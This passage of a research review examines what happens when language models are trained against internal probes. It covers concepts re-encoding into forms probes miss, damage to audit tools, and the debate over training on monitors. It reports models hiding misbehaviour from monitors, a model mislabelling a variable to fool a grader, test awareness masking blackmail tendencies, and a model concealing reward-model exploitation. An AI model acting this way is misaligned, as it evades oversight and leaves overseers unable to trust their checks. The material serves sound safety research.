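In an experiment with birth years, Deeb and Roger found that output training could remove facts the model had learned in fine-tuning, but not facts from pretraining. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Casper and colleagues also used fine-tuning to add the backdoors in their Llama experiments. If dispositions behave like facts in this respect, such tests will overestimate how well a method would remove a disposition that formed over a long period of training.

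A better test would reward a model for concealing mistakes on many kinds of task when nobody can check, without showing it a fixed trigger phrase. People who don't know which circumstances matter would then apply the method, and the researchers would measure concealment in circumstances that neither stage of training included.

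## How a penalised concept can survive in another form

An internal penalty constrains one measurement of the activations, such as a particular probe's score. A layer that computes thousands of numbers per token can represent the same information in many other ways that keep this measurement low. If the information helps with the task, the task loss rewards any form that later layers can use, including those the penalty doesn't affect.

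Suppose a concept lowers the task loss by 0.5, and its current form incurs a penalty of 0.8. Dropping the concept would reduce the total loss by 0.3, while moving it to a form that the penalty doesn't measure would reduce the total loss by 0.8. Moving a concept to another direction, layer or nonlinear form is called re-encoding, and gradient descent will favour it whenever small changes to the weights can produce it.

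### Hiding the author of a tweet

Researchers first studied this as a fairness problem. A system that screens job applicants should not use their race or gender, but a network may infer both from an applicant's writing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a popular remedy on tweets. They trained a network either to predict a tweet's sentiment or to detect whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that neither answer was correlated with the writer's race, gender or age.

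The remedy adds an adversary, a second classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the network's activations. The adversary learns to reduce its own loss, while the part of the network that produces the activations, the encoder, learns to reduce

task loss − adversary's loss

The encoder therefore improves by making the adversary fail. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was only 50–54%, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on its activations. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

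| Attribute and task | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mentions | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mentions | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mentions | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary had removed some of the information, but much less than its own score suggested. This is probably because the encoder kept changing as the adversary trained, so the adversary's failure showed only that its current decision rule no longer worked. The new classifier was trained against a fixed encoder. For the sentiment encoder, it correctly identified race for 56.0% of the tweets used in the encoder's training and 59.7% of tweets the encoder had not seen.

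Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Each helped in some cases, but none removed the information completely. Five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Restarting the adversary from scratch every few epochs did not help.

### Projecting a concept out

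Another line of work edits the activations directly. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which fits a linear classifier for the attribute and then removes its direction w, a vector of length 1, from every activation:

z′ = z − (w · z) w

After this step the classifier's score is the same for every input. The method then fits another classifier to the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats.

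Removing one probe's direction is usually not enough. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, the concept shifted only the first coordinate, but the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8) and put the two groups 1.67 standard deviations apart. Removing that direction leaves the direction (0.8, 1), along which the groups are still 0.47 standard deviations apart, so a new probe can find the difference. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), instead leaves only the second coordinate, where the groups have the same average.

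*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this with results on word representations. A single projection along the difference of means prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed the rest of the representation less.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, also removes the concept along the difference of means d, but it uses the probe to decide how much to subtract. If the activations have an average of zero, the edit is

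z′ = z − (g · z) d

where g points along the least-squares probe and its length makes g · d = 1. In the example, d is (1, 0) and g is (1, −0.8). An activation of (2, 1) therefore becomes (0.8, 1), whereas the plain projection would make it (0, 1). LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that one could predict from the second. Fel and colleagues explain that it makes the average activations of the groups equal, so that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, and that it does so with the smallest possible edit.

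The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural network classifier to choose each projection, in an attempt to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept too. But a method that stops one kind of nonlinear classifier may not stop another.

These methods were also designed for fixed activations. If training continues after the edit, the weights can change to restore the concept. Fel and colleagues studied this mainly in the image classifier trained on birds that always appeared against a matching background. They found that information about the background could move to a new direction, leave the layer, or remain in a nonlinear form.

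### Drift to a new direction

Suppose a concept lies along (1, 0) and a fixed probe reads that direction, so the probe's score is 1. Training then rotates the concept to (0.2, 0.98), which has almost exactly the same length. The probe's score drops to 0.2, and a penalty on the squared score drops from 1 to 0.04. If the later layers' readout rotates in the same way, it receives

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1.00

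just as it did before. The penalty has fallen by 96%, and the model's output has not changed.

In the bird experiment, the direction for the background barely moved during ordinary training. When Fel and colleagues penalised the classifier's reliance on the original direction, and kept the penalised direction fixed, the direction for the background moved away from it. The penalty still improved worst-group accuracy.

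A direction refresh counters drift by re-estimating the direction on the current model and moving the penalty to it. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there, averaged over ten runs. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the classifier's use of the background grew back between refreshes, and accuracy dropped more sharply after each one. The 85% and 95% figures come from earlier and later points in the same runs, so longer training may explain some of the rise, but the regrowth between widely spaced refreshes is good evidence that refresh frequency matters.

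Drift also occurs when no gradient flows through the probe's score, because the updates still alter the weights that produce the activations. That would explain why the scores moved in Wong and colleagues' runs, but not why they moved mostly downwards. A probable reason is that the penalty favours responses with low scores. If those responses share some internal feature, reinforcing them strengthens the feature, which may then lower the scores of other texts. This fits the finding that the drift disappeared when Wong and colleagues dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. More generally, models rewarded directly for low monitor scores can learn to produce them.

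### Erasure from the layer

Once frequent refreshes prevent drift, a classifier can satisfy a reliance penalty if it stops using the background or stops representing it. The form of the penalty affects which happens. The gradient × input penalty allows both, because one of its two factors measures how much of the concept is present.

Fel and colleagues tracked the average activations for the four combinations of bird type and background. Under the plain gradient penalty, the averages moved but stayed apart, so the background remained readable. Under gradient × input with refreshes, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged within each bird type.

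This erasure was only partial, since newly fitted probes, both linear and nonlinear, still detected the background with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.98. The nonlinear probe was better by at most 0.02, so the penalty had probably removed the missing information from the layer rather than changed it into a form that linear probes can't read. In ResNet-50, another image network, the background stayed linearly readable throughout training under the same penalty. When Fel and colleagues applied the penalty to layer 9 of the original network instead of its last layer, even the original probe kept an AUC of at least 0.98.

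Erasure may be fine for a bird's background, but not for a concept the model needs, such as the accounting assistant's concept of deception. Fel and colleagues prevented erasure by blocking the gradient through the factor for how much of the concept is present. When they let part of that gradient through, the background stayed readable up to a critical amount, then abruptly became much harder to detect. Heavier penalties lowered this critical amount.

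### Nonlinear encoding

A concept can also stay in the layer in a form that no linear probe can detect. Take two groups of activations:

group A: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)

group B: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and LEACE has nothing to remove. Any linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because each group contains an activation and its negative. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every activation in group A and −1 for every activation in group B, so it separates the groups perfectly. The information is in the covariance, since the coordinates rise and fall together in group A and move in opposite directions in group B.

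Later layers can easily make this information linear again. Many networks use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units can compute

ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂)

which is 2 for both members of group A and 0 for both members of group B. A linear probe on the next layer could then separate the groups perfectly.

Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied LEACE at layer 9 of the bird classifier and continued to train all the weights. At that layer, the original linear probe had an AUC of 0.44 for detecting the background and a newly fitted one had 0.59, both close to chance. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The average activations for land and water were equal, but their covariances pointed in different directions. The AUCs of both linear probes recovered within two layers.

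A developer who checked only layer 9 using only linear probes would have concluded that the background was gone. However, the method used in this case removes all linear information, which is a stronger intervention than most penalties. The reliance penalties at the same layer left the background readable by the original probe.

Language models have so far shown less sign of nonlinear encoding. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, a nonlinear probe's AUC for detecting harmful answers was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's. The difference was about the same in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty.

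### How fast a concept grows back

To explain how quickly re-encoding happens, Fel and colleagues analysed a linear network with two layers. Its input x contains some legitimate features and one unwanted feature u. The network computes

z = Wx

h = Pz

ŷ = w · h

The encoder W turns the input into an activation z, the projection P removes the directions that carried u at the time of the intervention, and the readout w produces the prediction ŷ. Such a projection corresponds to an extremely strong penalty. P stays fixed, but training continues to change W and w.

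Let Wᵤ be the column of W that determines where the encoder writes u, and let δ = ŷ − y be the prediction error. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes this column at the rate

rate of change of Wᵤ = −(Pw) × E[δu]

where E is the average over the data. Before the intervention, a well-trained network makes errors that are uncorrelated with u, so E[δu] is zero. The projection then takes u out of the prediction. If β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to u, the errors now contain −βu. With u scaled to have a variance of 1 and independent of the other features, E[δu] becomes −β, and Wᵤ starts to grow at the rate β(Pw).

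Suppose β = 2, Pw has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The first step raises the network's effective weight on u from 0 to 0.02. If Pw stays the same, the weight after n steps is

2 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

and reaches half its original value after 69 steps.

The initial rate of regrowth depends on how much the task would gain from the concept, not on how much of u survived the projection, so even a perfect removal gives no protection against regrowth. If the errors are uncorrelated with u, the rate is zero and the concept does not return.

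The formula also predicts that the concept will grow back along Pw, the direction the readout already uses for the legitimate features. Removing the concept again soon afterwards therefore removes some of the legitimate information too.

The analysis partly carries over to real networks, which are deeper and nonlinear. Fel and colleagues show that in a network where each layer adds to the previous activation, as in a language model, training pushes every layer below the projection to restore the concept in a similar way. When they applied LEACE to ResNet-50 on the bird images, the part of the background direction perpendicular to the original outgrew the remaining part within 20 steps. The cosine similarity between the background direction and the bird-type direction rose from 0.14 to 0.44, as the theory predicts. But a concept does not always become entangled with what the model is learning.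 In the sycophancy experiment, the sycophancy direction stayed nearly perpendicular to what the model was learning from the preference data.

### When refreshing makes matters worse

The obvious response to regrowth is to find and remove the new direction too. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with one ReLU block before the projection and another after it. The best possible accuracy on the network's task was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. They re-estimated the direction at various intervals and measured accuracy just after each new removal to estimate how well the network can perform without a linear form of the feature.

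| Interval between refreshes | Variance of the feature that a linear probe explains | Accuracy after a fresh removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 90–93% | about 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 1.4% | 80% |

With the longer intervals, the concept had time to return in a linear form. Each new removal then also took out legitimate information, and the network performed no better than chance.

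With the shorter intervals, the linear probe found almost nothing, but accuracy was nearly as high as without the intervention. The network still used the feature in a nonlinear form, roughly the feature multiplied by a legitimate one, and a nonlinear probe explained 99% of its variance. A developer who relied on linear probes would have concluded that the frequent refreshes had worked.

The nonlinear form develops more slowly because the model must simultaneously learn a strong enough signal and a way for later layers to decode it, and neither is of much use without the other. The linear form can use a readout that already exists. When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the projection, nothing could decode the nonlinear form, and accuracy fell to chance.

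The table comes from a single run, so the boundary between 10 and 20 steps may not hold in other runs. In five runs of a slightly different version of the experiment, refreshing the direction every 20 steps produced linear regrowth at first, but the nonlinear form had taken over after 600 to 800 steps. The length of training can therefore matter as much as how often the developer refreshes the direction.

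An independent toy experiment had a similar result with a penalty instead of a projection. A researcher trained a small 12-block network against a linear probe, refitting the probe every two steps. The network learned its task, which it could not do well without the penalised feature. A new linear probe at the penalised layer had an AUC of only 0.62, but probes on later layers became almost perfectly accurate. Because the network needed the feature, the experiment is weak evidence about cases where a model can earn the same reward honestly.

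### What slows re-encoding

Refreshes need to be frequent enough that the concept doesn't return between them, but if they are very frequent, a nonlinear form may eventually replace the linear one. A lower learning rate slows regrowth but also slows the rest of training. To choose an interval, a developer could track the size of the concept direction and how much the output depends on it, and refresh before either has grown much. A nonlinear probe would help detect a nonlinear form of the concept.

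Stopping early can also help if the unwanted concept is closely correlated with legitimate features. After the projection, the network can recover its performance by restoring the concept or by relying more on the features correlated with it. For a correlation of ρ, a simplified version of the linear theory gives

share of the original weight on u = 1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t))

where t is training time and μ sets the overall speed. The first exponential fades quickly and the second slowly, so there is a period in which the network has recovered most of its performance but not yet all of its reliance on u.

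With a correlation of 0.95 between u and the other features, stopping when the weight on the legitimate features peaks leaves 2% of the extra loss that the projection caused, and the weight on u is at 53% of its original value. If u were uncorrelated with the other features, its weight would be at 86% when the loss had recovered by the same amount. Early stopping therefore works best for a concept the model hardly needs, and it would do less against a shortcut that earns reward no honest method can match.

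Blocking gradients through the probe's score removes the most direct pressure on the activations, but the concept can still drift for the reasons given above. A frozen reader also prevents that drift from affecting the score, but training still puts pressure on the text, as seen in the moral lectures from the harmfulness experiment.

Penalising several layers at once may also make re-encoding harder. In the independent toy experiment, networks trained against probes on several layers combined task performance and concealment less well than networks trained against a probe on one layer. But Fel and colleagues point out that a concept might also spread across layers or token positions, or depend on more complicated combinations of features. Their experiments do not test these possibilities.

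None of these measures removes the model's incentive to use the concept. How quickly the concept returns depends on how much it still helps the model earn reward, so a developer can also slow re-encoding by changing the task to reduce that benefit. If the accounting assistant loses reward whenever it admits a mistake, training will keep favouring concealment in any form the penalty misses. Rewarding reports that admit mistakes as much as those that hide them leaves much less pressure for the concept to return.

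## What internal penalties cost the tools used in audits

Before releasing a model, a developer may audit it for harmful behaviour and the causes of that behaviour. The model's outputs don't always reveal these. A model might behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, or it might pursue an aim it never mentions. Auditors look for signs of this in the model's activations. An internal penalty changes those activations, so a developer who uses one may get better behaviour but lose some of the ability to check it.

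### How auditors read activations

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A feature dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder, needs no labels, but a person or another model must work out what each of its thousands of features represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that the outputs of such tools need interpretation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that needs no labels and produces readable text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ(z), without access to the original. Training reduces

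loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the verbaliser earns more reward for including it. The usual measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. This is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

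The loss does not require descriptions to be true. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

Even so, the descriptions can reveal aims that the model did not state. In a training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions of its activations characterized the variable as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had not written this.

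### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used the same tool in 2026 to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it blackmails him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

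Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the transcript as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

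These figures are rough. With 50 chances per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as showing awareness. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in its text. The better evidence is that the measured rate changed as expected, rising when the researchers added a direction for being tested to the activations and falling when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts produced equal or lower rates in all eleven evaluations where the researchers tried them, though several differences were within the noise.

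This awareness can affect behaviour. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a second Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which reads words from a model's activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers disabled these cues, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. A judge reading only the original answers could not have known that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

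Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects test awareness, hoping the model will behave in tests as it does in deployment. If the penalty removes the awareness, the tests become more informative. But if the awareness only changes to a form the auditors' tools can't read, the tests are as misleading as before, and the auditors can no longer detect that the model is aware of being tested.

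Such warnings are becoming more important. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work that could help safety within 18 months. Its focus now includes monitoring misalignment that models do not verbalise and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

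This trend makes damage to the tools that examine a model's internals more serious, but it also weakens penalties on outputs, because a judge has less to penalise if less of the model's reasoning appears in the text.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still "monitorable" after training depends on how much of the old monitor an auditor may replace. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

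| Level | What the auditor may change | What a failure shows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same probe | Nothing | The old probe no longer works | The concept is just as readable in another direction |
| 2. Linear refit | The direction | No linear probe found the concept at this layer | The layer holds it in a nonlinear form |
| 3. Nonlinear refit | The direction and the type of probe | This type of probe could not find it at this layer | A stronger probe, more data or another layer would reveal it |
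| 4. Another layer | The layer as well | The probes failed at every layer tested | The concept is spread across layers or tokens |
| 5. Another model | Everything | The other model could not find it in the text | The trained model represents it without showing it |

A success also means something different at each level. If only a probe on an earlier layer works, the concept may be lost at the penalised layer, and the output may not depend on it. A success at level 5 is not evidence about the trained model's activations, because it depends on how the other model reads the text. That model could detect an invented figure in the accounting assistant's report even if the assistant had no representation of deceit.

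Failure at level 3 is most informative at the last layer, where only the final readout still uses the activation. If a probe more powerful than the readout finds nothing there, the readout probably can't use the concept either. At earlier layers, the rest of the network may decode what the probe missed.

### Which probes survived training

The table shows how well probes detected the penalised concept in three of the language-model experiments by Fel and colleagues. The figures for the number puzzle are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones. The other figures are AUCs. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

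| Experiment | Penalty | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | Attached score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Number puzzle | Detached score or frozen reader | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | Attached score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Sycophancy | Gradient × input | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |

In the number puzzle, attached and detached penalties suppressed cheating equally well, so attaching the score did extra damage without reducing cheating any further. If a developer had kept using the original probe, it would have done little better than guessing.

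In the harmfulness experiment, the original probe had an AUC of 0.87 after the model was trained with no harm penalty. Its AUC was 0.84 to 0.86 after training with detached scores, whether from the current model or a frozen reader. It was 0.86 or 0.87 after training on outputs with DPO or RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on the best of its own answers, but these two methods reduced harmfulness less.

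In a control experiment, Fel and colleagues added an attached gradient to an output loss. The original probe's AUC was 0.82 without this gradient and 0.67 with it for Mistral, and 0.84 and 0.74 for Llama. Refitting the penalised probe throughout training did not protect the original one. This is good evidence that the gradient through the activations causes most of the damage, although each result comes from one run.

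A concept's direction can move far without making the original probe useless. The difference of means for harmfulness rotated by up to 62 degrees in Mistral with an attached score. It rotated by about 50 degrees with a frozen reader, but the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84. A developer can't tell from the rotation alone whether a probe has failed.

The vision experiments show failures at higher levels. At layer 9 of the bird classifier, LEACE caused failures at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, while the reliance penalties caused none. At the last layer, the plain gradient penalty and two related forms preserved the original probe. The most accurate penalties reduced its accuracy to near chance.

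A small drop in AUC can mean a large drop in the share of bad responses caught. Auditors who review thousands of responses need a threshold that flags few innocent ones, say 1%. If the scores of sycophantic and innocent responses follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.981 corresponds to catching 73% of sycophantic responses at that threshold, and 0.931 to catching 41%. Under the same assumption, in the harmfulness experiment an AUC of 0.87 would correspond to catching 23% of harmful responses, 0.84 to 18% and 0.64 to 3%. Real scores may not follow these curves, and training can shift all the scores so that the old threshold no longer gives 1% false alarms.

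### Why a refit may not help an auditor

Refitted linear probes recovered the concept in all three language-model experiments. But the researchers knew which concept to look for and had labelled examples of it, such as transcripts in which a model opened the forbidden file. An auditor searching for an unknown failure has no such examples. If the accounting assistant conceals mistakes only when someone mentions the logs, and nobody knows this, an auditor can't collect the activations from those occasions to fit a probe.

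The auditor may not notice that the original probe has failed. After 400 updates with an attached score, the original probe for Mistral had an AUC of 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes still reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87. Without labelled examples, the auditor would see only low scores on harmful answers and couldn't tell them from the low scores that safe answers would get.

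Examples of ordinary deception are easy to make and might serve as a substitute. It is uncertain how well they would work, because Natarajan and colleagues found that the best probe differs between types of deception. A penalty could also change how a model represents its own concealment without changing how it represents lies that a user asks it to tell.

The tests also used texts in which the misbehaviour was visible. For the number puzzle, Fel and colleagues evaluated the probes by running the original model's transcripts through each trained model. They did the same with a fixed set of harmful and safe answers. A competent language model probably represents the fact that someone in a transcript is opening a forbidden file, whether or not it would open the file itself. If a refitted probe detects this, it shows that the trained model still understands what it reads. It is weaker evidence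 that a probe could detect an intention the model never puts into words, which is the kind of detection the auditors of Opus 4.6 needed.

### Tools that need no labels

Feature dictionaries and natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem, because a developer can train new ones on the penalised model without knowing what is wrong with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its training data included invented documents about 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

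An auditing agent then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. The researchers trained the natural language autoencoder and the feature dictionary on general text that contained none of the invented documents. Agents with the autoencoder could find the answer without searching the training data. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The feature dictionary did not reliably help.

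The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under audit, so it inherited some knowledge of the documents. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network revealed the link to reward models, while one trained two thirds of the way through revealed only particular biases.

This is the best evidence that an auditor can find an unknown aim without labels, but nobody had penalised the model's activations for revealing that aim. A penalty could make the search harder in two ways. First, the loss rewards descriptions for explaining variance, and a penalised concept may account for very little of it. Suppose a concept accounts for 2% of the variance before training and 0.1% afterwards. Omitting it from the description then lowers the variance explained by only about 0.1 percentage points, when 20–40% already goes unexplained. Later layers could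 still amplify the weak signal and use it.

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the penalised model, so it may be worse at describing deception if the penalty has weakened that model's ability to represent it. A developer could start from a copy of the original model instead, but that copy might misread activations that training has changed.

The J-lens doesn't need labelled misbehaviour either. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes with each of its inputs, and the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. The result is still one linear map per layer, so a developer could recompute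 it after training with fairly little compute. But it would probably miss any concept that a layer stores only in nonlinear form.

### Whether the damage spreads

Internal penalties can damage probes that weren't used in training. In the harmfulness experiment, the attached penalty was computed only from layer 19, but probes that Fel and colleagues had fitted to the original model's other layers lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The gradient passes through every layer below the penalised one, and the layers above receive altered activations, so an auditor can't avoid the damage just by keeping a spare probe at a nearby layer. When Wong and colleagues used a detached score, the drift was more localised, and they found none at the earliest layer they tested.

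Frozen readers mostly prevented this spread. The original probes stayed within 0.03 of the control at every layer for Llama, but deteriorated more in the final layers for Mistral.

These probes were all meant to detect the penalized concept, so the results don't show whether a penalty on harmfulness would also damage a probe for test awareness, or another kind of tool. Simple geometry suggests that the direct effect on other concepts could be small. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, removing everything along the first removes only 9% of the squared length of the second.

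But training through the probe also changed the activations more broadly. They grew longer, and some eventually passed the length at which the training code excluded them from the penalty, so the measured loss could be low because the penalty no longer applied to them. A feature dictionary fitted to activations of normal length might misread much longer ones. A natural language autoencoder is less vulnerable to the increase in length because it first rescales every activation to length 1.

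Output penalties can also damage audit tools, but mainly those that read text. When Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, three others also became much less accurate. A fair comparison of the damage therefore has to include judges as well as internal tools.

### Measuring the cost

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. To assess an internal penalty this way, a developer would need tools and data it had not used in training.

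Before training begins, an audit team would set aside probes for the penalised concept and for unrelated ones, a feature dictionary, a natural language autoencoder and several judges. It would also keep private labelled examples, including pairs of identical reports where the assistant overlooked a mistake in one case and concealed it in the other. The training team must not use any of this to set the penalty's strength or choose which saved version of the model to keep. Even choosing the version that scores best on the reserved tools would favour models whose faults they miss.

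The training team would then train copies of the same starting model with an attached internal penalty, a detached internal penalty, an output penalty, or no penalty. The copies with no penalty are needed because ordinary training can also make old tools less accurate. The comparison should use versions with similar behaviour and ability, because a very weak penalty would leave the tools intact only by barely changing the model.

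A tool can't detect misbehaviour that a successful penalty has removed. The remaining cases might be unusually hard to detect, so testing only those could make the tools look more damaged than they are. One solution is to plant a second hidden behaviour that none of the penalties targets. If that behaviour stays about equally common in all four groups, a fall in its detection rate is better evidence of damage to the tools.

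For each tool, the auditors would measure

cost = detection rate with no penalty − detection rate with the penalty

at the same rate of false alarms. Suppose a tool detects 80% of cases after training with no penalty, 78% after an output penalty and 60% after an internal one. The costs are then 2 and 20 percentage points. The auditors should measure them once with the original tools and again after refitting, using only the information that a real auditor would have. Labels for the planted behaviour would be available for scoring the tools but not for refitting them.

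Auditors need many examples to detect a small drop in a tool's performance. They would need about 290 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 70% at the 5% significance level. They also need several training runs per method, because they can learn little about how much a method varies between runs from one model, even with hundreds of responses. They should repeat the measurements as training continues, since the original harmfulness probe for Mistral was slightly better than guessing after 50 updates with an attached score but worse than guessing after 400.

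## The dispute over training on internals

Researchers disagree about whether the benefits of internal penalties outweigh this drawback. Some think developers should never train on the signals they use to find misbehaviour, and others think this rule is too strict. The dispute involves two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the method fails to make a model better. The other is that it destroys the evidence of whether the model is better, which could be true even if the method usually works.

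### The argument against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). He wrote that developers should train only on a model's output, not on the method that produces it or on their analysis of that method, because they need the analysis to find out when the model is misbehaving. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

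The full argument needs four premises:

1. The detector misses some misaligned internal states.
2. Training can reach those states at least as easily as it can make the model aligned.
3. After training, a good score no longer distinguishes hidden misalignment from alignment.
4. The developer has no other test that does.

The claim that the method fails depends on the second premise, which the experiments support in some settings but not others. Probe penalties made models solve number puzzles honestly, but in Wong and colleagues' programming task, the models learned to write cheats that the probe missed.

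The claim about evidence doesn't depend on the second premise. Suppose a penalty makes nine out of ten accounting assistants honest, and the tenth conceals its mistakes in a form the probe can't read. The penalty has mostly worked, but all ten assistants get the same good score, so the developer can't tell which one to withdraw. Yudkowsky grants that some of the pressure goes towards better thoughts, so a successful experiment does not refute his version of the claim.

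Activations are useful for checking a model partly because ordinary training applies no loss to them directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, notes that activations and written reasoning may both contain information that training penalises in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If training also penalises signs of that intent in the activations, the developer has one fewer place to look for it.

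### What a reserved test is worth

Matt MacDermott has put numbers on the difference between training against a detector and testing with it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum post from April 2026, recounts his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 90% produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but training can easily find a way round it. If the developer adds the test to the loss, every model passes and about 10% are aligned, as before. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

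(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The example assumes that the penalty achieves nothing, which favours the opponents. But even if the penalty worked fairly well and raised the share of aligned models to 40%, with every model still passing, the developer would have done better to keep the detector as a test.

The example leaves out the cost of discarding models. Only 18% of them pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average. Now suppose there is a second test with the same error rates. Penalising with one test and checking with the other gives

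(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%

and takes two or three attempts. Reserving both tests gives 90% if their errors are independent, but takes about eleven attempts. A developer who can afford only a few training runs might reasonably prefer the penalty.

This depends on the second test not tending to miss the same models as the first. If 55% of the misaligned models that survive the penalty also pass the second test, the figure drops from 86% to 52%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely the failures of different tools correlate, which nobody has measured well.

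### Does leaving activations alone protect them?

The rule against training on internals assumes that a tool stays reliable if training doesn't use it. Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI report a counterexample in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained models to write Python functions while showing them the test case. Because of a penalty on length, models earned the most reward by hardcoding the expected answer. A July 2026 review, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, describes the paper at length.

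After ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The share of the models' responses that endorsed this kind of cheating rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The review concludes that the models had come to represent cheating as honest. If so, the general probes were no longer detecting deception because the models' representations contained less of it. A new probe fitted to this form of cheating still had an AUC of 1.00.

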